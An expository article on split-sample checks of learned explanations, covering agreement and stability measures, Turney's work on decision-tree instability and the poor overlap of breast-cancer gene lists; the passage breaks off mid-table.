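# Split-sample checks of learned explanations: fitting a rule on one half of the data and comparing it with the other half

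## How the check works and what its results can mean

A split-sample check tests an *explanation*, which is a compact description, learned from data, of what an outcome depends on. The analyst divides the data into two parts, runs the same method on each, and compares the results. An explanation can be a rule such as "the pump fails when the water is hot", a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer), a list of genes, a sentence, or a circuit inside a neural network. The *learner* is the whole procedure, including all its settings, that turns a sample into an explanation.

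Every sample contains patterns that arise by chance. A learner that tries hundreds of candidate conditions will find some that separate the cases well only in that sample. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. The rule fits chance patterns in the sample, so it does better on its own data than on new data. The check is useful because a chance pattern in one half of the data would appear in the other half only by coincidence, while a real pattern should appear in both.

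The idea comes from the statistics of testing people. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula behind *split-half reliability*, in which a psychologist scores two halves of a test and sees how closely the scores match. Researchers later divided the people instead of the questions. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, mentions a random division by Larson in 1931. Mosier's *double cross-validation* of 1951, described in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient* (Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker, 1979), went further by fitting a regression equation on each half and using each equation to predict the outcomes in the other half.

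### The procedure

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves of equal size, keeping related cases together.
2. Run the same learner on each half from the beginning, including any selection of features and any tuning of settings.
3. Apply each rule to the half it did not come from, and count how often it is right.
4. Apply both rules to a common set of inputs and count how often they give the same answer. Separately, compare the parts the two rules consist of.
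5. Repeat with a fresh random division, many times, and average.

This is close to the method in Turney's 1994 technical note *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, which gave the name *stability* to the expected agreement between two rules that a learner produces from two samples of the same source. Turney generates the common inputs artificially, so the analyst can use as many as they like. For a given pair of rules and n inputs, the standard deviation of the measured agreement is at most 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 inputs and half a point for 10,000. Applying a rule takes much less computation than learning one, so in practice people use many inputs and a moderate number of splits. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses ten splits and divides the answers within each exam question so that both halves cover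 the same questions.

Step 5 matters because different random splits of the same data can give widely different estimates, as Fava (2025) points out in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*. Averaging over splits reduces this variation, but not the error that comes from having drawn a particular sample, since every split reuses the same cases. A hundred splits are therefore not a hundred independent tests, and valid confidence intervals need special methods, such as Fava's. The error from ignoring this can be large. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a related procedure with 90 cases and 1,000 features, and found that intervals designed to miss the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

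A fair comparison of two explanations requires fitting both to the same amount of data, so the check uses equal halves, even though an unequal split is better for testing predictions alone. *Cross-Validating Regression Models in Marketing Research* found that more cases should go to fitting than to testing, with the best share for testing peaking at about 40% in medium-sized samples and falling in very small or larger ones. If the learning method involves randomness, the analyst also needs two runs on the same half to see how much of the disagreement comes from that randomness rather than from the data.

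### Three different questions

Agreement between the two halves can mean three different things. *Transfer accuracy* is how often a rule fitted on one half is right about the labelled cases in the other half, so measuring it requires the true outcomes. *Prediction agreement* is the share of a common set of inputs on which the two rules give the same answer. It doesn't use the true outcomes, so two rules can agree on every input and both be wrong. *Structural overlap* is how much the two explanations share in their parts, such as features, conditions or edges. Measuring it requires only the two explanations, without any inputs.

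Turney argues against structural measures because they are tied to one format, so they can't be used to compare a tree with a neural network, and because they count two trees as different even when the trees are logically equivalent. This is a good objection if the aim is to rank learners, but it is weaker if someone means to act on the explanation, because then it matters a lot which feature the explanation names.

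An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A company has a record of 200 tasks that it gave to an AI system, 80 of which failed, and it wants a one-line explanation of the failures. It randomly splits the record into two halves of 100 tasks, each with 40 failures. The learner produces rule A, "the task fails if the prompt is long", from the first half and rule B, "the task fails if the prompt contains code", from the second.

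| | Rule A (long prompt) | Rule B (prompt contains code) | Always "no failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on its own half | 86% | 84% | 60% |
| Right on the other half | 74% | 74% | 60% |

Both rules overfit, scoring at least ten points lower on cases they weren't fitted on, but they still beat the constant answer by 14 points. With 100 test cases, the standard error of a 74% score is about 4.4 points, so this lead is unlikely to be luck.

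The company then applies both rules to 100 more inputs. Each rule flags 40 of them as likely failures, and both rules flag 30 of the same inputs.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The rules give the same answer on 30 + 50 inputs, so prediction agreement is 80%. Part of that would happen anyway. Two unrelated rules that each flag 40% of inputs would both flag 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and both pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which makes 52% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is the standard correction:

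κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The *Jaccard index* of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number found in either. For the flagged inputs, it is 30 / (30 + 10 + 10) = 0.6. For the features the rules use, it is 0 / 2 = 0, because one rule uses only "long prompt" and the other only "contains code". So the two rules transfer fairly well and agree moderately in their answers, but share no features.

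Kappa is one case of a general formula that Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) give in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*. The formula subtracts the similarity expected by chance from the measured similarity, then divides by the most that was attainable above chance. Kappa reaches 1 only when the two rules give the same answer on every input, so it penalizes rules that flag different numbers of inputs. If rule B flagged only 10 inputs, all of them among the 40 that rule A flags, the two would agree on 70% of inputs, compared with 58% expected by chance. Kappa would be 0.29, even though B looks like a stricter version of A.

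The analyst also has to choose what counts as chance agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares language models and starts from the fact that accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes will agree on at least 81% of questions. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) raises the same problem with kappa. Two lists of six answers that differ in one place get a kappa of about 0.71, and much of that may only reflect that both are mostly correct. If rules A and B are also right on 74% of the further inputs, then with unrelated mistakes they would agree on 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5%, and the corrected figure drops from 0.58 to 0.48. This baseline is better for finding shared mistakes, but it seems too severe for checking an explanation, because the analyst hopes the rules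 will agree by being right. However, transfer accuracy has already measured that part, so the 0.48 fairly indicates what agreement adds.

Structural overlap also needs to be corrected for chance. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of how consistently an algorithm picks features. They found that some, including the plain Jaccard index, rise with the length of the lists even when the features are chosen at random. Two random lists of five features out of ten share 2.5 on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about one third, while two random lists of eight out of ten score about two thirds. An overlap of 0.6 can therefore be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on the length of the lists and the number of features available.

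The choice of common inputs affects the example more than any of the corrections. Rules A and B agree on most inputs because long prompts tend to be the ones with code. Turney identifies correlated attributes like these as a source of instability, because the learner scores them almost equally and small differences between the halves determine which it picks. He recommends exposing this by testing on inputs where the attributes are not correlated. Suppose the company writes 100 test prompts, 25 for each combination of long or short, with or without code. The two rules now agree on exactly 50, chance agreement is also 50%, and kappa is zero. The earlier kappa of 0.58 came entirely from the correlation between length and code in ordinary use. It is still the right figure for someone who only wants predictions and expects the inputs to stay as they are, but zero is the relevant figure for someone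 planning to reduce failures by shortening prompts.

### Four ways the results can come out

Taking transfer accuracy and agreement together gives four combinations, each with a usual reading.

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good transfer** | A supported rule | Several equally good rules |
| **Poor transfer** | A rigid learner | Overfitting |

A rule transfers well if it does better than the best constant answer, which scores 60% in the example, and not just better than a coin flip. The cut-offs between high and low agreement are conventions. For example, Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale that rates values above 0.75 as excellent and values below 0.40 as poor.

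When both are high, the data support the rule. But the check can't detect a recording bias that both halves share. If the staff who logged the tasks tended to record failures only when prompts were long, both halves would yield the same misleading rule.

Good transfer with low agreement suggests *equally good rules*, different explanations that predict new data about equally well. The invented example is a case of this, at least once the correlation is removed. When accuracy is high, the difference between the rules can be hard to see in their predictions. Two yes-or-no rules that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. The analyst then has to compare the rules' structure, or their predictions on unusual inputs.

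High agreement with poor transfer indicates a learner that hardly responds to the data. Turney's extreme case is a "learner" with a constant output, which is perfectly stable. More generally, he notes that strengthening a learner's built-in preferences makes it more stable, whether or not those preferences lead towards the truth. In the example, a learner that always returned "no failure" would score 100% agreement and 60% accuracy. Kappa can expose this learner, because chance agreement is also 100% and Lippitt and colleagues set the resulting zero divided by zero to 0 by convention. However, it can't expose a learner that always returns the rule "long prompt", whatever the data contain.

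Overfitting produces poor transfer and low agreement, because each rule has fitted chance features of its own half. The same result appears when there is no pattern to find, or when there is one but half the data is too little to find it.

### What the check judges

After the check, the company will probably run the learner again on all 200 cases and use the resulting rule. The check tested the learner on 100 cases at a time, so it did not test this final rule.

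Drasgow and colleagues used simulation to measure how far double cross-validation underestimates the accuracy of equations fitted on all the data. In one of their populations, 12 variables could account for at most 45% of the variation in an outcome. They scored each regression equation by the squared correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes. Double cross-validation with 60 cases, split into two halves of 30, gave an average score of 0.260. This was close to the true value for equations fitted on 30 cases (0.246) but well below the value for equations fitted on all 60 (0.353).

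As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, accuracy generally improves with more cases, so a test on reduced samples tends to make the final rule look worse than it is. Agreement between halves probably understates the final rule's stability too, since Turney lists larger samples first among the ways to make a learner more stable. Psychologists can correct for halving with the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation r between two half-tests into 2r/(1 + r) for the whole test. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies it to repeated trials of language models on questions with irrelevant text added, where an average half-to-half correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark becomes about 0.84. The formula works because a full score is the sum or average of two half scores. It does not carry over to a rule refitted on all the data, because that rule is not the sum or average of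 two half-sample rules.

Sample size is only part of the problem. Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted on other samples from the same population, not the error of the particular model being checked. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) likewise treats the result as a measure of the training procedure. A rule fitted on the full data may be better or worse than the average rule that procedure produces.

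Three neighbouring methods are easy to confuse with the split-sample check:

- Ordinary *cross-validation* divides the data into several parts, often ten, leaves out each in turn, fits on the rest, and averages the error on the parts left out. It involves no comparison of explanations, and with ten parts any two of the fitted rules share eight ninths of their training cases, so a resemblance between them would prove little.
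- *Cross-fitting* means fitting on one part and evaluating on the other, swapping the roles, and combining the results. Steps 2 and 3 of the check are cross-fitting with two parts.
- The *bootstrap* makes new samples by drawing from the original data with replacement. Nogueira and colleagues describe it as the typical way to measure the stability of feature lists; its samples are full-sized, but they share many cases, whereas two halves share none.

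### Keeping related cases together

The check assumes that no case in one half has a close relative in the other, such as a paraphrase of the same prompt, a second scan of the same patient, or that patient's sibling. If one does, transfer accuracy rises because the learner has in effect already seen the test case, and agreement rises because both halves share the same chance features. This passing of information from test cases into the fitting is called *leakage*, and it is common. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), collected 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors in their field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers, and every field had leakage among its problems.

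The remedy is to keep related cases together when splitting the data. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, gives the example of putting all samples from one patient in the same part. It also warns against processing the data before splitting it. Some researchers had copied rare cases to balance their data and then split it, which put copies of the same case in both parts.

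How much this matters depends on the data and the learner. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), on software that sorts purchases into categories, compared a random split with one that kept identical items on the same side. For models that learn from the words in an item's description, the random split overstated accuracy by between 0.8 and 8.6 points.

Grouping related examples before splitting the data works much better than splitting at random and then searching for near-copies. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) uses a collection of posts, many of them machine-made variants of other posts. It reports that a search for shared runs of five units of text caught the near-verbatim copies but missed the paraphrases. The solution was to trace every variant to its parent post and keep each family within one part of the split.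 *Not Safe for All* (2026) kept each image-generator prompt and its five dialect paraphrases on the same side from the start. By contrast, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) keeps an effect only if it has the same sign in odd-numbered and even-numbered rows of the data. This is a sensible filter against flukes, but splitting by row number ignores families, so examples written from one template can fall on both sides.

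Grouping also reduces the amount of evidence. Suppose the company's 200 tasks were 40 tasks in five wordings each. Each half should contain all five wordings of 20 tasks. If the wordings of a task nearly always succeed or fail together, the other half provides about 20 independent tests of a rule instead of 100. The standard error of the 74% rises from 4.4 points to almost 10, and a lead of 14 points over "no failure" could easily be due to chance.

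## Decision trees learned from two halves of the data

In the early 1990s, Peter Turney and a colleague at the National Research Council of Canada used decision trees to find the causes of low yield in a manufacturing process. A program learned a tree from a batch of factory records, and process engineers read the tree to see what was going wrong. The engineers often had good reasons to think the causes stayed much the same over time. But different batches of records gave radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them, even when Turney could show the trees predicted low yield accurately.

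In his 1994 note, he quantifies the instability that bothered the engineers. He says the central motivation for wanting a stable learner is to detect changes in the process. If a learner gives nearly the same tree as long as the process stays the same, a very different tree is a sign that the process has changed. With an unstable learner, the engineers can't infer this from a new tree.

Trees are prone to this problem because of how programs build them. C4.5, the program Turney discusses, scores every attribute (a recorded property of a case, such as a temperature) by how well it separates the outcomes. It puts the best one at the top, divides the cases by that attribute, and repeats this within each group. When two attributes have nearly the same score, a few cases determine which one goes on top, and everything below may change too. Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability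 and Active Learning*, give an example from medical records on the lymph system. C4.5 built a tree with five questions from 106 records. When they added one more record, it built a tree with nine questions and a different question at the top. Only one path from top to bottom contained the same questions in both trees.

### Agreement and stability

Turney's definitions involve two separate sources of cases. The training cases come from the real process, and each has a known outcome. The inputs for comparing two rules have attribute values but no outcomes, and they can come from any distribution the analyst chooses, which he calls D_A. He took the first definition from an unpublished manuscript by Cullen Schaffer and added the second:

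agree(f₁, f₂) = the probability that f₁(a) = f₂(a), for an input a drawn from D_A

stable(L) = the expected value of agree(L(t₁), L(t₂)), for two independent training samples t₁ and t₂ of the same size

Here f₁ and f₂ are any two rules, and L(t) is the rule that learner L produces from sample t. Agreement is therefore a property of two rules, while stability is a property of a learner for a given kind of data, sample size and choice of D_A. Calling C4.5 stable or unstable makes little sense without specifying those three conditions.

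An analyst usually has only one dataset, so the algorithm in the note creates each pair of samples by splitting that dataset in half, as in the procedure from the previous section. For each of m random splits, the learner builds a tree from each half, and the analyst records each tree's accuracy on the opposite half. The analyst then draws n random inputs from D_A and records the share on which the two trees have the same output. The average of the 2m accuracies estimates predictive accuracy, and the average of the m agreement shares estimates stability.

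With m = 100 and n = 10,000, this means building 200 trees and making a million comparisons. Building the trees and measuring their accuracy require known outcomes, but comparing their predictions doesn't. Later researchers could therefore try to estimate the error of two neural networks on unlabelled data from how often they disagreed.

Random halving also mixes early and late records, so a change in the process can't explain why the two trees differ. It could explain differences between the engineers' trees, which came from batches collected at different times. Measuring agreement both ways would have helped the engineers find the cause. If trees from random halves agreed on 90% of inputs but trees from successive batches of the same size agreed on only 60%, the process had probably changed. If both figures were 60%, the learner was more likely the cause.

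### Comparing answers instead of the text of the trees

Turney objects to *syntactic* measures of how similar two trees are, such as the number of attributes they share or the Levenshtein edit distance, which is the number of small edits needed to turn one tree into the other. He argues that these measures tend to be ad hoc, since there is no clear basis for deciding, for example, whether a changed threshold should count as much as a changed attribute. He also objects that each measure works for only one way of writing rules and counts rules as different even when they are logically equivalent.

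Suppose one tree first checks whether the temperature is high and, if it is, whether the pressure is high. Another tree checks the pressure first and then the temperature. Both predict low yield only when both readings are high, so they give the same answer for every input, although no test is in the same position in both trees. For yes-or-no attributes, Turney proves that two rules have 100% agreement exactly when they are logically equivalent, as long as D_A gives every combination of values a nonzero probability.

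A measure of meaning should work this way, but agreement ignores which questions a tree asks and in what order, and the engineers probably cared about that. Someone who takes the top question to be the main cause will draw different lessons from those two trees. Two trees can also agree on most inputs while reaching their answers through different questions. Dwyer and Holte therefore add *region stability*, the probability that a random case passes the same set of tests in both trees, in any order, and gets the same answer. It is stricter than agreement, but it can still count logically equivalent trees as different. If all four combinations of temperature and pressure are equally common, the two equivalent trees have a region stability of only 25%, because only the cases where both are high pass the same set of tests in both trees. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability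 in Decision Tree Models*, instead match up the paths of the two trees, as part of a method for choosing stable trees.

### Testing on inputs that never occurred

The note's most distinctive choice is to compare the trees on artificial inputs. Turney explains it with an old story about a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped. A pupil plucked a chicken and presented it as a person. Among the things the philosopher had met, "person" and "featherless biped" covered exactly the same ones, but the chicken showed that they differ in meaning. Following a suggestion that goes back at least to Rudolf Carnap, Turney treats the meaning of a description as what it would cover in all possible worlds. He therefore prefers a uniform D_A, in which every combination of attribute values is equally likely, so no attribute is correlated with any other.

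Two attributes, a1 ("the valve is open") and a2 ("the warning light is on"), might always coincide in the data. One rule might then predict low yield when a1 is true, and the other when a2 is true.

| a1 | a2 | Same answer? | Share of real cases | Share of uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| Yes | No | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | Yes | 60% | 25% |

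The rules agree on 100% of real cases but on only 50% of uniform inputs, the rate expected by chance for two unrelated rules of this kind. More data like the real cases wouldn't help to choose between them.

However, the algorithm might not reveal this. If a1 and a2 coincide in every case, they have the same score in both halves, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first column will choose a1 both times. Agreement will then be 100% on any inputs. The attributes Turney describes are highly correlated but not identical, so a1 can score slightly higher in one half and a2 in the other. The analyst has to compare the columns directly to catch exact duplicates.

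One objection to uniform inputs is that some of them may never occur. If opening the valve switches on the light, nobody will have to make a prediction for an open valve with the light off, so it doesn't matter that the rules disagree there.

Uniform inputs can also hide disagreements that do matter. Suppose the real pressures are spread evenly between 8 and 10, but faulty readings have stretched the recorded range to 0–100. Two rules with thresholds of 8.5 and 9.5 will disagree on half of the real cases, but on only 1% of inputs generated evenly across that range. Rules with many conditions cause a similar problem. If a rule predicts low yield only when five yes-or-no conditions all hold, it will do so on one uniform input in 32, so two such rules with no conditions in common still agree on 94% of uniform inputs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero here, but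 the note's definition of agreement includes no such correction.

As with the company's two rules about failed tasks, the right inputs depend on how people will use the rule. Real cases suit a rule that will only make predictions. Dwyer and Holte used real cases, setting aside a third of each dataset to measure both errors and stability. Artificial inputs suit the factory engineers, who wanted to know the causes and might replace the valve but leave the light alone. Even then, low agreement only shows that the data don't settle the choice between a1 and a2, so someone would have to experiment with the valve.

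The analyst can also shuffle each column of the real data separately, which breaks the correlations but keeps each attribute's usual values, so a few faulty readings have little effect. Turney also considers reversing every correlation, but shows that this is sometimes impossible. If a1 and a2 always match and a3 is always their opposite, the reversed data would need a1 and a2 both to match a3 while being opposites of each other. Since building the trees takes most of the computation, it seems sensible to report agreement on both real and artificial inputs. A large gap between the two is a sign that the agreement depends on correlations in the data.

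### How precise the estimate is

For a given pair of trees, each comparison in step 4 is like a coin flip that comes up "same answer" with some probability p. The average of n flips has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half, giving the bound of 0.5/√n. The bound doesn't depend on the number of attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are about a billion possible inputs, but 10,000 of them are still enough for a good estimate.

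Turney gives a similar bound for the number of splits, stating that with m splits the standard deviation of the estimated stability is at most 0.5/√m. His proof takes the worst case, in which the two trees from a split agree on everything or on nothing with equal probability, and treats the splits as independent coin flips. But all the splits divide the same dataset, so they are independent only if we take that dataset as given. The bound correctly limits how far the average over m random splits is likely to be from the average over all possible splits of this dataset. Stability, however, concerns new samples from the process that generated the data, and across such samples the standard deviation of the estimate can be much larger than the bound.

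In an invented dataset of 10,000 cases, a1 and a2 differ in 500. In the process that generates the data, each attribute is right in half of the cases where they differ. The learner returns whichever attribute was right more often in its half of the data. Two independent samples would lead to the same rule half of the time, so with uniform inputs the true stability is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. In any one dataset, though, one attribute will usually be ahead by luck. For example, a1 might be right in 255 of the 500 cases and a2 in 245, a lead of 10.

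| Lead in the whole dataset | Average agreement over all splits |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 60 | over 99% |

When the lead is zero, any advantage for a1 in one half means an equal advantage for a2 in the other, so the halves almost always give different rules. When the lead is large, both halves favour the same attribute. Across possible datasets, the average agreement is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, which gives a standard deviation of 14 points. Under the note's bound, the standard deviation should be at most half a point for m = 10,000.

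*Crossing the Validation Crisis* restates a formula from Nadeau and Bengio (2003) that describes this situation. As *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives it, the variance of an average over m splits is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

where σ² is the variance for a single split and ρ is the correlation between the results of two splits. The part σ²ρ remains however many splits there are. The formula only requires every split to have the same variance and every pair of splits the same correlation, so it applies to agreement as well as to accuracy. In the invented example ρ is one third. The standard deviation falls from 25 points with one split to 16 with ten, and can never go below 14. After ten or twenty splits, the analyst would do much better to collect a new batch of data than to keep splitting the old one.

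O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that the variance in measures of predictive performance similarly separates into one part from the sample and another from the random splitting. Only the second part depends on how the analyst arranges the splits.

In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies in leading journals that used cross-validation to compare predictive performance. In 204 of them, the researchers used tests that wrongly treated overlapping results as independent. In simulations, the false positive rate of these tests rose towards 100% as the number of repetitions grew.

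### Ways to raise stability

The note lists at least three ways to make a learner more stable. The first is to use more data, which reduces the influence of chance features of the sample. The second is to strengthen the learner's *bias*, its built-in preference for some rules over others, for example by forbidding large trees. The third is to give the learner a memory of the rules it produced before.

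The constant-output learner from the previous section has the strongest possible bias. Its L(t₁) and L(t₂) are always identical, so its stability is 100% for any choice of D_A. Turney concludes that a measure based on stability alone would be of little interest. He thinks a slight bias away from the truth can be worthwhile if the gain in stability is greater than the loss in accuracy. He leaves open several questions, including how to weigh stability against accuracy.

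He also claims that strengthening a bias always increases stability, which is too strong. Suppose again that low yield occurs exactly when temperature and pressure are both high, and that each is high in 70% of cases, independently of the other. A learner that can use two questions will find the exact rule in almost any reasonably large sample, so its stability is close to 100%. Restricting it to one question rules out the exact rule and leaves a choice between temperature and pressure, which are each right 79% of the time. Small differences between samples then decide which one it picks. Two samples give the same rule about half of the time, so stability on uniform inputs falls to about 75%.

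The third method would suit the factory. The learner keeps the tree from the first batch, and when the second batch arrives, it chooses between the old tree and a new one based on the accuracy and stability the users want. The engineers would then see a new tree only when there was a good enough reason. A split-sample check, however, has to clear the learner's memory between the two halves. Otherwise the second tree depends on the first half of the data, and the two trees agree partly for that reason.

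Turney reports no experimental results, although he thanks two people for their help with experiments on the stability of C4.5. *Improving Stability of Decision Trees* (Last, Maimon and Minkov, 2002) gives figures for eight datasets, using his idea of agreement on generated inputs. The paper's method has a stronger bias than C4.5, because every question at the same level of the tree must concern the same attribute and each split must pass a strict statistical test. Its stability averaged 84.9%, compared with 74.9% for rules derived from C4.5 trees, but its accuracy was lower, at 71.8% compared with 74.3%. The C4.5 figures come from an earlier study by Pedro Domingos, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the trade-off in the note.

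*Bagging*, which builds many trees from resampled data and combines their answers by majority vote, was both more stable and more accurate than the C4.5 rules, with 81.9% stability and 77.3% accuracy. But the bagged models were far too long for an engineer to read, averaging about 1,500 conditions and conclusions, compared with 36 for the C4.5 rules.

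## Gene lists for predicting breast cancer outcome

Around 2002, several research groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours and looked for short lists that could predict whether the cancer would spread. Doctors wanted such a list because most women who received chemotherapy or hormone therapy after surgery would have survived without it. The lists predicted outcomes fairly well, but they had hardly any genes in common. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) compared some of them. A list of 456 genes and a list of 231 shared 17 genes, and the list of 456 shared only two with a third study's list.

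The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and statistical methods, any of which could have explained the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues ruled out all these explanations by taking one group's data and method and changing only which patients they analyzed.

### Building the 70-gene list

The data came from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and its partner Rosetta Inpharmatics, whose researchers used chips that measure the activity, or *expression*, of about 25,000 genes at once. Their patients were young women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. They built the list as follows:

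1. Keep the roughly 5,000 genes whose expression varied clearly between tumours.
2. Choose 78 patients at random. For each gene, calculate the correlation between its expression and the outcome, which is good if the patient went more than five years without a distant metastasis (a tumour elsewhere in the body).
3. Rank the genes by the size of the correlation, whether positive or negative, and keep the top 70.
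4. Classify a new tumour by how closely its expression of these genes matches the average among patients with a good outcome.
5. Test this classifier on 19 patients left out of step 2.

In a follow-up study, the classifier also predicted survival in a larger set of 295 tumours. It later became a commercial test called MammaPrint.

### Many lists from one dataset

Ein-Dor and colleagues used data on 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. They repeatedly picked 77 of the patients, listed the 70 genes most correlated with outcome, and compared the lists. Any two groups shared at least 58 patients, so the researchers also repeated this with bootstrap samples to imitate separate studies more closely.

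| Lists compared | Average number of shared genes, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| From groups of 77 with at least 58 patients in common | 33.7 |
| From bootstrap samples of 77 | 12.2 |
| Chosen at random | 0.8 |

The last figure is 70 × 70 / 5,852. The overlap is far above chance, so the lists do reflect something real. But even when most of the patients were the same, the lists shared fewer than half of their genes (a Jaccard index of about 0.32). The bootstrap figure is probably still too high an estimate of the overlap between two separate studies, since all the samples came from the same 96 patients.

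The researchers then kept the same training patients and built one classifier from the genes ranked 1–70, another from those ranked 71–140, and so on. Seven of the lower groups predicted as well as the top 70, including the group ranked 701–770. The groups share no genes, so these classifiers are different rules that predict equally well.

This could have resulted from how the original researchers divided their patients, so Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the procedure for 1,000 random divisions into 77 training and 19 test patients. In over 70% of these divisions, at least one lower group made no more errors than the top 70, either on the training patients or on the test patients. There were about four such groups on average.

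Nineteen patients are too few to distinguish good classifiers from slightly better ones. If a classifier is right about 75% of the time, its score on 19 patients has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With more than 80 groups of genes to try, some of the lower-ranked groups will match the top group by luck. Repeating the divisions doesn't fully solve this, because every division reuses the same 96 patients. I think the result is good evidence that many lists predict about equally well, but not that the top 70 genes have no advantage.

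### Why the lists change but the predictions don't

Ein-Dor and colleagues found that 1,234 of the 5,852 genes were related to survival, at a threshold where about 10% of such findings should be false. This left more than a thousand candidates for the 70-gene list. The listed genes typically had correlations with survival between 0.3 and 0.5, and the differences between them were small.

To see how much these correlations vary by chance, the researchers split the patients into separate groups of up to 48 and measured each gene's correlation in each group. Extrapolating to 77 patients gave a standard deviation of about 0.1. This is too small to make a gene with a correlation of 0.4 look unrelated to survival, but large enough to change the ranking drastically. If two genes have true correlations of 0.35 and 0.30, with independent errors of this size, the weaker gene will rank higher in about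 36% of studies. Even genes ranked around 1,000th had a real chance of reaching the top 70 in another sample.

This is the same problem as choosing between two attributes for the top of a decision tree, but with many more candidates. The classifier can still predict outcome because it combines 70 genes, whose individual errors largely cancel out.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every gene on a list has a correlation of 0.4 with the tumour's growth rate, and growth rate has a correlation of 0.5 with outcome. The genes are otherwise unrelated to each other and to outcome.

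| Genes averaged | Correlation with outcome | Correlation between the averages of two lists with no shared genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 70 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

With 70 genes, it hardly matters which ones are on the list.

### How many patients a repeatable list needs

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to share half of their genes.

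Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012) explain the same kind of model in detail in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*. Each gene has a true score, which is its correlation with outcome across all patients, and a measured score, which is the true score plus random error. The researchers first apply Fisher's transformation to the correlations, which makes the error variance about 1/(n − 3) for every gene, where n is the number of patients in the study. They assume that the true scores follow a bell curve across genes, with variance V.

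Two studies of n patients will then produce scores that correlate across genes by

ρ = V / (V + 1/(n − 3))

When there are many genes, the expected overlap depends only on ρ and the share of genes that make the list. If the list is the top 1% of genes, an overlap of 50% requires ρ to be about 0.9. The required correlation is so high because the list has a sharp cut-off and many genes lie close to it.

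The 2006 study estimated V at about 0.0045 in one breast cancer dataset and 0.0030 in another. Putting these values into the model gives the following overlaps for lists of the top 1%:

| Patients in each study | V = 0.0045 | V = 0.0030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 2% |
| 600 | 25% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 42% |
| 3,000 | 58% | 51% |

For two separate studies of 77 patients each, the model predicts that lists of 70 genes would share only about two. We should therefore expect overlaps roughly as small as those between the published lists, even if every group had made no mistakes. The model also implies that the top correlations are inflated, because genes reach the top partly by luck. With 77 patients, a gene with a measured correlation of 0.4 would have a true correlation of only about 0.1 on average.

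A study's gene list can match the true list better than it matches another study's list, because the true list contains no error. Zuk and colleagues found that the overlap with the true list reaches about 50% at around 1,000 patients. They also found that the top of the ranking is much more sensitive to error than the ranking as a whole.

Ein-Dor and colleagues first tried to check the 2006 model by dividing real datasets into separate groups and comparing the gene lists from each group. The average overlap varied a lot between datasets and sometimes fell as the groups got larger. They point out that this could happen even after trying every possible division, so more splits would not have helped, as with Turney's trees. They used simulated patients instead.

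Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets covering 1,372 patients to test the 2006 forecast of 20% overlap at 500–800 patients. Lists of 100 genes overlapped by an average of 1.3% when each came from 100 patients, and 16.6% when each came from 600. Kim considers this a good match for the forecast. But two random groups of 600 drawn from 1,372 patients share about 260, so lists from two separate studies of that size would probably overlap less.

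### Different genes, similar predictions

Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, argue that reproducibility should be measured by whether gene lists classify individual patients in the same way, not by how many genes the lists share. They applied five published predictors to the same 295 patients. Two of these predictors, the 70-gene list and the recurrence score, which was then entering clinical use, have only one gene in common.

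| | Recurrence score low or intermediate | Recurrence score high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
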